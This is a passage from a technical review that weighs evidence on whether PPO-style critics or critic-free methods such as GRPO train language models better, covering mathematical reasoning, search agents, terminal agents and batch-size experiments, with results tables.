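GRPO has become the best-known critic-free method. In the paper that introduced it, Shao and colleagues used GRPO and a learned reward model to train DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper did not test GRPO against PPO, so these gains show that GRPO works but not that it works better than PPO.

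GRPO beat two forms of rejection sampling, in which a model trains on its own correct answers, in a test on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. Rejection sampling does not penalise wrong answers and treats all correct answers alike, so the result supports using graded rewards and penalties. It does not show whether a critic helps, because none of the methods used one.

DeepSeekMath also lists results for models that other groups had trained with PPO. One of these, Math-Shepherd-Mistral 7B, scored 33.0 per cent on MATH. But DeepSeekMath-Instruct had already reached 46.8 per cent before any reinforcement learning, so the difference between the two models came mostly from earlier training. The paper's case for GRPO therefore rests on the resources and difficulty involved in training a critic, and on the improvement over the starting model. DeepSeek published a comparison with PPO only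 later, in its work on DeepSeek-R1.

### Adoption by developers

Wei and colleagues report that critic-free training is now common among open-source developers. Sun and colleagues name two prominent examples: DeepSeek-R1, trained with GRPO, and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, trained with RLOO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to work from 2026, adds Mistral's reasoning model Magistral, whose training computes advantages from groups of replies. It also lists a well-known exception, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with a critic. None of these works counts how many developers use each method, and companies that keep their training private may have chosen differently.

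The popularity of critic-free methods is weak evidence of their quality, because developers mostly say they choose them to save computing resources, not because they tried both kinds of method and kept the better one. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training with rule-based rewards, states that researchers favour methods such as RLOO and GRPO because leaving out the critic saves computation. A developer with limited GPU memory could sensibly choose GRPO even if PPO produced a slightly better model. NVIDIA did compare PPO with RLOO before releasing its 70-billion-parameter model, but its choice adds no evidence beyond that comparison.

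Many developers also adopted GRPO after seeing how well DeepSeek-R1 performed. But a model's performance depends on its pretraining, data and computing budget as well as its reinforcement learning algorithm, so R1's success is weak evidence for GRPO itself. PPO's earlier popularity is weak evidence too. Ahmadian and colleagues trace PPO's status as the standard method to its use in the first influential RLHF papers, before anyone had shown that language models needed a critic.

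## Mathematical reasoning results and the case for keeping the critic

Researchers who favour critics blame weak PPO results, such as those at Cohere and NVIDIA, on poor critic training. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, where a reply can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A critic can help most with long replies, by separating useful steps from mistakes, but long replies also make the critic hard to train.

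### Why critics fail on long replies

A critic usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the layer that outputs next-token probabilities replaced by a value head that outputs a single number. The value head is initially untrained, so its first predictions are close to arbitrary.

The new layer can also slow the training of the rest of the network. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded the gradients of a critic for a 35-billion-parameter model. The value head had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99 per cent of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Training code normally scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a set limit, so the head's large gradient repeatedly shrank the much smaller updates to the other layers as well.

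Starting the critic from a reward model causes a different problem. A reward model learns to score only complete replies, so its output halfway through a reply has little meaning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, states that the resulting error depends on a token's position and favours shorter replies. This would be consistent with the 16-token PPO replies in the Cohere study, if its critic started from a reward model.

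The single reward at the end makes the critic's task even harder. Every token in a failed reply has the same target, including the tokens of a sound opening. The critic can learn that the opening was not at fault only by comparing many replies. Early in training, it also sees few correct long replies. Shen and colleagues found that only 5.0 per cent of their initial policy's replies longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8 per cent after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained on the early replies can learn that long replies almost always fail, which later stops being true.

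These errors also do more damage in long replies when $\lambda$ is below 1. At $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage falls from about 5 per cent for a 60-token reply to below $10^{-22}$ for a 1,000-token reply.

### How accurate critics are

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured the critic's errors directly while training DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH. At each reasoning step, they had the policy write 256 independent continuations and took the share that reached the correct answer as the step's true value. They counted the critic's prediction as accurate if it fell within 0.05 of that value. Its accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65 per cent.

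The critic often gave high values to steps that did not lead to a correct answer and low values to good steps, and its errors grew towards the end of the reply. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the openings of replies resemble earlier training data, so the critic can rely on memorised patterns there, while later steps vary more.

They also tested whether the critic could rank alternatives. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a reply and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than the 20 per cent expected by chance. This is a serious weakness, because the main reason to use a critic within a reply is to tell better steps from worse ones.

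By a common measure, the same critic looked well trained. Explained variance compares the critic's remaining error with the variation in the target:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target}-V_\phi)}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target})}$$

The critic's explained variance ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 in these experiments, where 1 is a perfect fit. A critic can reach that range without distinguishing between steps. For example, if the policy solves half the problems 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time, a critic that only separates the two kinds of problem, and predicts 0.95 or 0.05 at every token, leaves 0.0475 of the total variance of 0.25 unexplained. Its explained variance is 0.81, but it is no more useful within a reply than a group average.

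*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a conventional critic trained to predict the success of a newer model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-8B-Base. The critic had learned only a little about individual steps. It picked the best of two candidate steps 60 per cent of the time, the best of four 39 per cent and the best of eight 20 per cent, compared with 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent by chance.

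### What accurate values are worth

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling to find out what better value estimates would achieve. Their method, VinePPO, samples nine continuations from the policy at each step of a training reply and uses their average reward as the value of that step. It then computes advantages as PPO does at $\lambda=0$. The policy does not train on the continuations.

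Between 70 and 90 per cent of these estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. The average of nine rewards of 0 or 1 cannot be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, so most of the accurate estimates must have come from steps where success or failure was nearly certain. VinePPO also identified the best of five next steps far more reliably than the critic did.

The training comparison used DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and GSM8K. PPO, RLOO, GRPO and VinePPO all started from the same fine-tuned models and trained on 64 replies per question. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched widely for good PPO settings, including $\lambda$, and used the same settings for VinePPO. For RLOO and GRPO, they started from PPO's settings and tuned them further.

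VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH. It reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps with the 7B model and 9 times fewer with the 1.1B model. Sampling the continuations made each step slower, but VinePPO still took less time overall. Since VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, the result is good evidence that inaccurate value estimates were limiting PPO's performance.

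VinePPO, however, has no critic. Its success supports assigning credit within a reply, but a trained critic would bring the same benefit only if its value estimates were nearly as accurate as those from sampling.

### Pretraining and separate lambdas

Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), from 2025, was an early attempt to fix the critic for long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues first freeze the policy, generate replies with it and train the critic on the replies' final rewards. They start updating the policy only after the critic has learned to predict the policy's success.

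VC-PPO also uses two values of $\lambda$, one for the policy's advantages and one for the critic's targets. When $\lambda$ is below 1, a target based on GAE includes the critic's own predictions, so the critic partly learns to match its own output. VC-PPO sets $\lambda=1$ for the critic, so every target is the reward that the reply received. The policy keeps $\lambda=0.95$ to reduce variance.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) show in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a critic can predict its self-referential target well even when that target is wrong. With $\lambda=0.99$ for both networks, the critic's explained variance quickly approached 1, but policy training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final reward instead made the policy more stable and quicker to improve.

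A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 for the policy still almost removes the final reward from early tokens in a long reply. VAPO, a later method that builds on VC-PPO, adjusts the setting to the length $L$ of each reply:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whether the reply has 1,000 tokens or 20,000. Shen and colleagues use $\alpha=1.5$, which gives a weight of about 51 per cent. Qi and colleagues use 0.4, which gives about 8 per cent, so their advantage estimate relies much more on the critic.

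Shen and colleagues also changed the critic's pretraining data. VC-PPO pretrains the critic on replies from the initial policy, few of which are both long and successful, so they added replies from stronger policies. Their critic made better predictions early in training, and the 35B policy averaged 80.8 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9 when the critic had learned only from the initial policy's replies. Their critic also had five times as many pretraining replies, so variety may not explain the whole gain. The stronger policies came from earlier experiments, so a developer training a model for the first time would not have them.

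Changes to the value head gave mixed results. Initializing the head with smaller random weights cut the critic's early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and its final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Raising the gradient limit from 1 to 10 reduced the share of scaled-down updates from 99.7 to 12.5 per cent, but the final loss stayed at 0.20.

### VAPO against DAPO

Several teams trained the same open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which makes their published results easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues collected scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition.

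| Method or model | Source of the baseline | AIME 2024, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| VAPO | Critic | 60.4 |
| DAPO | Group | 50.0 |
| VC-PPO | Critic | 48.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Critic | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | Group | 47.0 |

DAPO is a modified GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain more probability before clipping applies, discards groups whose replies are all right or all wrong, and gives every token equal weight in the loss. VAPO scores 10.4 points higher than DAPO, the largest published advantage for a critic in this group of results, but VAPO changes more than the source of the baseline.

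VAPO uses DAPO's looser clipping and equal token weights, and both methods sample several replies per prompt, so these features can't explain VAPO's 10.4-point lead. But VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct replies, through an extra loss term that needs no critic. The lead therefore combines the effects of the critic and the imitation loss. Adding the imitation loss to DAPO would help separate the two.

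VC-PPO already had the pretrained critic and separate lambdas, but it scored 1.2 points below DAPO and 11.6 below VAPO. VAPO extended VC-PPO with the length-dependent $\lambda$, the looser clipping, equal token weights, repeated sampling and the imitation loss. Only the length-dependent $\lambda$ concerns the critic. The pretrained critic was not enough to beat a well-designed group-relative method, and much of VAPO's gain over VC-PPO may have come from changes that could help training with or without a critic.

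### Plain PPO with lambda set to 1

Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1 per cent using ordinary PPO without VC-PPO's fixes. Its developers set both $\lambda$ and the discount $\gamma$ to 1 and, according to Zhang and colleagues, found training notably stable. With these settings, the critic serves only as a baseline, as it did in Ahmadian and colleagues' best PPO run, which involved much shorter replies.

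Open-Reasoner-Zero's score is 1.1 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B's, which comes from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on the same base model. The two projects did not share training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero used synthetic problems and finished with 13,000 difficult ones, while DeepSeek has not released its data. The small gap is therefore not evidence that PPO is better, but it shows that PPO can train a large reasoning model to a similar standard.

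*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has a more direct comparison, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. A program generated the puzzles and checked the answers. The reward had one part for the required format and another for the correct solution.

PPO achieved clearly higher accuracy and reward than REINFORCE++ and GRPO, and GRPO performed worst. But PPO was 138 per cent slower than REINFORCE++, which is probably why Xie and colleagues chose a modified REINFORCE++ for their main model. They were not promoting a new critic, so their result is less suspect than most of the evidence for critics. However, they published the comparison as smoothed training curves, without a table of scores. Zhang and colleagues report that PPO used $\lambda = 1$ in this experiment,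 and they caution that results on a single type of logic puzzle may not carry over to mathematics or code.

### Bounded values and raw advantages

Qi and colleagues built their method, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), by correcting one failure at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have brought the training reward close to 100 per cent. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds, or about 1,000 passes over the problems, which made it a severe test of stability.

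Ordinary PPO collapsed even at $\lambda=1$. PPO's clipping limits the relative change in each token's probability, so with a 20 per cent limit one token's probability can rise from 0.001 to only 0.0012, while another's can rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues changed the actor objective to DPPO, which sets the same absolute limit for both tokens. Clipping therefore caused the collapse in this test, although the critic could easily have been blamed.

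They next lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99, so that the critic's errors would affect the policy more, and training became unstable again. Part of the cause was that a conventional value head can output any number. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the critic predicts 1.3, even a correct reply has an advantage of −0.3 at $\lambda=1$, and training discourages it. BPCO passes the head's output $z$ through a function that keeps every prediction within the reward range:

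$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\right)$$

This removed the extreme predictions and allowed the training reward to approach 1.

BPCO also omits the advantage normalization used in many PPO implementations, which subtracts the batch mean from every advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. When the policy solves nearly every problem, a correct reply might have an advantage of 0.02 in a batch whose mean is 0.03. Subtracting the mean makes that advantage negative, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the error. With raw advantages, the updates shrink as the policy improves. In the small test, this change made little difference to the training reward but improved accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data.

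The complete method adds a length-dependent $\lambda$ and critic targets based on final rewards. The length-dependent $\lambda$ was a compromise. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 then declined. Setting $\lambda=1$ avoided this decline but made training slower.

### One reply per prompt against sixteen

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO under closely matched conditions. Both used DPPO as the actor objective and trained on the same total number of replies. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 replies per prompt and BPCO sampled one, so BPCO covered 16 times as many prompts in each round. The comparison also included a second critic-based method, which used VC-PPO's separate lambdas and VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ but kept unbounded values and normalised advantages.

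| Starting model | Training data | BPCO compared with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,300 maths problems (DeepScaleR) | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | DAPO-Math-17K | Better |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | DAPO-Math-17K | About equal |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended prompts scored against rubrics | Faster at first, about equal at the end |

Qi and colleagues measured mathematical performance by accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 sampled answers to each problem. In the rubric experiment, another language model scored each reply against criteria written for that prompt. The results are reported as training curves, which show the direction of each difference more clearly than its size.

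This comparison is among the best-controlled evidence for using a critic. Both methods used the same actor objective, so it could not favor either one, which matters because DPPO had proved important in the earlier tests. BPCO did at least as well as the group-relative method in every setting, with both verifiers and rubrics.

Besides the critic, the two methods differ in how many prompts they train on. In a batch of 1,024 replies, BPCO would train on 1,024 prompts and Dr. GRPO on 64, so BPCO may have gained partly from seeing more varied problems. This variety is a benefit of having a critic, since a group-relative method needs several replies per prompt, but it is separate from the benefit of assigning credit to individual tokens. Testing the BPCO critic with 16 replies per prompt would separate the two effects. The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation needed to train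 the critic, since it matches only the number of replies.

### Critics given reference answers

BPCO can also give the critic information that the policy does not receive. In mathematics this is the reference answer or an official solution, and for open-ended prompts it is the scoring rubric. Developers discard the critic after training, so the finished model works without this information.

A critic given the answer has an easier task because it can compare a partial reply with the known result, while an ordinary critic would have to solve the problem to judge the reply. On the 40,300 problems, reference answers sped up training, raised the critic's explained variance and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Official solutions gave a modest improvement, although they existed for only about 7,300 of them.

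This arguably gives the critic-based method an unfair advantage. Dr. GRPO also benefits from the reference answer, because the verifier uses it to score every reply, but Dr. GRPO receives only the resulting reward. The comparison is still fair for a developer choosing a method for tasks with reference answers, since a critic can make fuller use of them. It does not fairly test whether a critic is better than a group average when both have the same information.

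BPCO's results do not depend entirely on this help. In the rubric experiment, BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO whether or not its critic received the rubric, and the critic did no better with the rubric than without it. In the small test with 1,460 problems, reference answers made accuracy on AIME 2025 rise faster but also peak and begin to fall earlier, a sign of overfitting.

### Adding a critic to grouped replies

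Shen and colleagues tested a critic without changing the number of replies per prompt. Their method, S3AC, combines the critic pretraining described above with a length-dependent $\lambda$. They compared it with GRPO-X, an updated version of GRPO, using the same starting models, training data and basic actor objective. Each score is the average of three to seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science.

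| Starting model | Replies per prompt | GRPO-X | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

S3AC led in all four cases, by 0.6 to 4.1 points. Both methods had several replies per prompt, so S3AC's lead cannot come from needing fewer. This partly answers the objection to the BPCO comparison, because the critic still helped when both methods had the same grouping.

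In all but the 397B experiment, S3AC also used the critic to select prompts of medium difficulty before generating replies. This accounts for about 1.5 points of its largest lead, 4.1 points on the 35B model, which scored 79.0 instead of 80.5 with uniform selection. GRPO-X could have used a similar method based on past success rates. On the 397B model, S3AC led by 2.2 points without prompt selection. For the two larger models, GRPO-X also included a control on the policy's randomness that S3AC lacked, so the critic was not the only difference between the methods.

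S3AC scored about as well with one reply per prompt as with groups. On the 35B model, it scored 80.9, compared with 70.4 for REINFORCE++ and 67.4 for FlashREINFORCE, another critic-free method that uses a batch average. Both critic-free methods improved at first and then deteriorated. This is strong evidence for using a critic when sampling only one reply per prompt, but it does not bear on group-relative methods, which need at least two. On R1-Distill-1.5B, however, FlashREINFORCE scored slightly higher than S3AC, at 30.4 versus 29.8.

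### Critics that reason before predicting

Shan and colleagues think conventional critics have a deeper limitation than poor training. A conventional critic computes each value in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential steps than this allows. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it does not establish that a conventional critic cannot compute accurate values for ordinary mathematics problems.

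They also tested the idea by training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of the same fixed policy, with ten runs per size. Larger critics were no more accurate, and results varied widely between runs. Shen and colleagues found lower loss for a 397B critic than for a 35B one, but their critics predicted the success of different policies and learned from different amounts of data, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

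Shan and colleagues propose an alternative, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), in which the critic writes out its reasoning. It reads part of a solution, discusses progress and errors, and scores the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt also contains the policy's size and recent success rate. The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5 and then trains on real outcomes, with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$ for predicting $\hat v$ when the result was $r$. Training on outcomes matters because the chance of success depends on which policy is solving the problem. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

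The main comparison used Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on DeepScaleR problems with eight replies sampled for each of 128 prompts per step. GRPO, RLOO, VC-PPO and GenAC differed only in how they calculated advantages. GenAC used the group average as the baseline for the whole prompt and a critic only for later points in the reply, so the critic supplemented the group average rather than replacing it.

| Method | Training runs | Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks |
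|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 49.96 (range 49.50–50.22) |
| RLOO | 1 | 49.93 |
| VC-PPO | 3 | 50.85 (range 50.39–51.23) |
| GenAC | 1 | 51.90 |

GenAC had the highest average, 1.9 points above GRPO's mean and 1.05 above VC-PPO's. Its lead over VC-PPO came mainly from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, both small test sets. VC-PPO's mean was slightly higher on MATH500, AIME 2025 and Minerva. GenAC was run only once, and it beat the best VC-PPO run by only 0.67 points. The evidence that its critic predicts success more accurately is much stronger than the evidence that it trains a better policy.

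### Conventional critics in other researchers' hands

The VinePPO, VC-PPO, VAPO, BPCO, GenAC and S3AC papers all report good results for their own methods. Researchers tend to put more effort into their own method than into the baselines, and are less likely to publish a new method that loses. The Cohere study has the same weakness, but in favor of dropping the critic. Results are therefore especially useful when a team tests a critic it did not invent.

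VC-PPO provides the clearest evidence for keeping the critic. All three VC-PPO runs scored higher than all three GRPO runs, by an average of 0.9 points, although Shan and colleagues describe the final policy as "only marginally above the value-free baselines". VC-PPO also learned faster early on, before its advantage shrank. Shan and colleagues wanted to show that a conventional critic was inadequate, so they had no reason to exaggerate VC-PPO's performance.

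Qi and colleagues had less success with a critic that combined repairs from VC-PPO and VAPO. When they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with it, accuracy on AIME 2025 stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and in the rubric experiment the final reward was slightly below Dr. GRPO's. With bounded values and raw advantages added, the same basic design matched or beat Dr. GRPO. These results support the view that many of the failures come from training details rather than from using a critic. They also mean that a developer who adopts a published critic recipe can still end up with a worse model than GRPO would have produced.

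## The case that the ranking depends on task and batch size

Some researchers think neither family of methods is better in general, because a critic helps under some conditions and hurts under others. On this view, two careful experiments can rank PPO and GRPO in opposite orders and both be right. The evidence comes partly from agents, which take several actions per task, and partly from a large experiment that deliberately varied the conditions.

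### Three studies of search agents

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both PPO and GRPO to train search agents, which are language models that can query a search engine while working on a question. The agent reasons, writes a query and receives three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It can take up to four actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise.

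GRPO learned faster than PPO with all four starting models. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the time PPO's critic takes to warm up. But after many steps, GRPO's reward collapsed while PPO's remained stable. Jin and colleagues describe the final training rewards as comparable and prefer PPO for its stability.

*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a modified agent. After each search, the agent states whether the passages were useful. It earns an extra reward if a separate ranking model, which compares the passages with the correct answer, agrees. GRPO trained steadily, but PPO often collapsed. During these collapses, the reward and the variety of the output dropped together, and the agent began to write repetitive or meaningless text.

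In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reused Search-R1's data, retriever and exact-match reward, but with a shorter prompt that tells the agent to search or answer directly, without writing out its reasoning first. GRPO was again the method that collapsed.

| Study | Reward | Settings | Less stable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Exact match | λ = 1, γ = 1; critic's learning rate ten times the policy's | GRPO |
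| Li and colleagues | Answer, plus a reward for each judgement | λ = 0.95, γ = 0.99; one learning rate listed | PPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Exact match | Search-R1's data and retriever; prompt without reasoning | GRPO |

All three studies tested their agents on the same seven question-answering datasets. The next table shows the average accuracy across them, in per cent.

| Study | Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
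|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 43.1 | 35.0 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, base | 30.3 | 31.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.3 | 39.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 39.5 | 42.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, base | 29.8 | 33.1 |
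| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | 32.4 | 34.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 | 32.0 |

Some of these averages differ from those published by Li and colleagues, who included an eighth dataset of questions about invented people and works. Their two PPO-trained base models scored 38.8 and 29.1 per cent on it, while every other model scored below 8. A misplaced decimal point would explain both scores, which raise PPO's average to GRPO's level for the base models. Without this dataset, GRPO leads by 2.4 to 4.3 points for all four models.

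Xu and colleagues published overall scores of 43.3 for GRPO and 42.2 for PPO at 7B, but the two scores were averaged differently. The GRPO score weights two groups of datasets equally, while the PPO score weights each dataset equally. The two methods tie when their scores are calculated the same way.

The 7B results of Xu and colleagues also suggest, though only weakly, that the ranking depends on the type of question. PPO was ahead on single-hop questions, which need one fact, by 52.0 to 51.2 per cent, while GRPO was ahead on multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, by 35.5 to 34.8 per cent. The evidence is weak because these gaps are small, PPO won on two of the four multi-hop datasets, and GRPO was ahead on all seven datasets at 3B.

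At 7B, the PPO agent searched almost twice as often as the GRPO agent on single-hop questions (an average of 1.96 searches, compared with 1.03), with almost the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues think errors in the critic's predictions kept PPO from discouraging unnecessary searches. But the reward did not penalize searches, so it gave neither agent a direct incentive to avoid them.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

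Li and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO identical settings to make their comparison fair, but two of those settings, $\lambda$ and the discount $\gamma$, affect only PPO's advantages. If the code applied $\gamma=0.99$ at every token, a reward 100 tokens away would count for 37 per cent of its value. With $\lambda=0.95$ as well, PPO would rely almost entirely on its critic at the start of a long reply. Jin and colleagues set both to 1, so errors in their critic could not bias the advantages.

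The critic's learning rate may matter too. Jin and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for the critic and $10^{-6}$ for the policy. Li and colleagues list only $10^{-6}$. If they used it for both networks, their critic's learning rate was a tenth of Jin and colleagues'. The extra rewards for judgements also changed what the critic had to predict. Any of these differences could have destabilised PPO without affecting GRPO in the same way.

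Stability also varied between studies that used the same algorithm. Jin and colleagues found PPO stable with Search-R1's original prompt, but when Xu and colleagues trained PPO with that prompt, it collapsed as the agent wrote more and more separate passages of reasoning. Their 7B model reached only 40.3 per cent in this test, and they could not fully reproduce the published accuracy. They say other groups have had the same difficulty.

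PPO's largest lead, 8.1 points on the 7B base model in Search-R1, is weaker evidence for critics than it first appears. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model with smaller groups, accuracy rose from 35.0 per cent with groups of five to 36.3 with groups of three and 41.0 with single replies, which they treat as plain REINFORCE. Dropping the group comparison therefore recovered 6.0 of the 8.1 points. Xu and colleagues also had their best results with REINFORCE, at 42.5 per cent for the 7B model and 32.8 for the 3B model.

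Two details of the Search-R1 comparison make its scores harder to interpret. When a run diverged, Jin and colleagues went back to the last stable checkpoint, so a collapsed GRPO run may have had less useful training than the PPO run it was compared with. They also give a batch size of 512 without saying whether it counts prompts or replies. If it counts prompts, GRPO generated five times as many replies per step as PPO.

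Batch size and task are unlikely to explain why Search-R1 and ReSeek disagree. Both used a batch size of 512, similar questions and the same family of models. The PPO settings and the reward are more likely causes.

Results from other tasks are also mixed. Wei and colleagues cite two papers in which PPO did better than GRPO. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested classical control problems, such as balancing a pole, and found PPO stronger on those with longer episodes. *Turn-PPO* (2026), which estimates advantages for whole turns of a conversation or task, also reported PPO ahead of GRPO for agents that act over several turns. In *RAGEN* (2025), another study of multi-turn agents, the ranking varied by task.

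### An experiment across batch sizes

Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, designed an experiment to find out which conditions matter. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The rest trained small networks on control problems, which need so little compute that they can be repeated many times.

The runs combined different tasks, batch sizes and degrees of reliance on the critic.

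| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small neural network | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest trajectory | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128, 512 and 2,048 |
| Policy updates per run | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Runs per configuration | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The terminal agents operate a computer by typing commands, and a hidden test script checks the machine's final state and sets the reward. In mathematics, a verifier checks the answer. The control problems are Pendulum, in which the policy swings a pole upright, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a simulated animal run. In both control problems, the policy receives its reward only at the end of the episode, as a language model usually does.

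PPO and GRPO used the same actor objective. In the language tasks, this objective dropped a token from the update if its probability under the current policy was less than half, or more than five times, its probability when sampled. The two methods therefore differed mainly in how they calculated advantages and in how many replies they sampled per prompt, which was one for PPO and usually 16 for GRPO.

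PPO used the length-dependent $\lambda$ from VAPO, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. On a long reply, these values give the final reward a weight of about 0.005, 14 and 51 per cent respectively in the first token's advantage. At $\alpha=0.1$, that advantage depends almost entirely on the critic. The critic trained on final rewards for all three values of $\alpha$.

Wei and colleagues count one method as ahead when the difference in mean scores is more than twice its standard error, and they call smaller differences ties.

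### Results in mathematics and terminal tasks

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average reward on two terminal benchmarks, both in per cent.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
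| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. GRPO caught up as the batch grew, and at batch sizes of 1,024 and above it led or tied every version of PPO. The starting model scored 20.0 and even the worst run more than doubled that, so the choice between PPO and GRPO had a much smaller effect than training itself.

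PPO had larger leads in the terminal tasks, of 2.9 to 4.7 points at a batch size of 128 and 4.6 to 5.9 points at 512. At 2,048, all three methods were within 0.6 points of one another. At the smallest batch size, most of PPO's lead came from TB-Lite, the easier of the two benchmarks. On the other benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, GRPO and the $\alpha=1.5$ version of PPO both scored 17.3.

Heavy reliance on the critic helped only with small batches. In mathematics, PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ was 2.1 points ahead of GRPO at a batch size of 4, but 2.0 points behind at 1,024. The versions with $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.5 matched GRPO at the largest size.

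This may help explain why PPO did badly in ReSeek. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 on a 500-token reply corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.04, which bootstraps more heavily than any setting Wei and colleagues tested. Their results suggest that such a setting would put PPO at a disadvantage with a batch of 512 or more. The results do not explain why PPO's training collapsed, because PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ remained usable in the mathematics runs.

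The mathematics data probably suited GRPO. Wei and colleagues kept only problems that a related model solved between one and four times in five attempts. On such problems, fewer groups are wasted because all their rewards are identical. On a broader set of problems, GRPO might have needed a larger batch to catch up.

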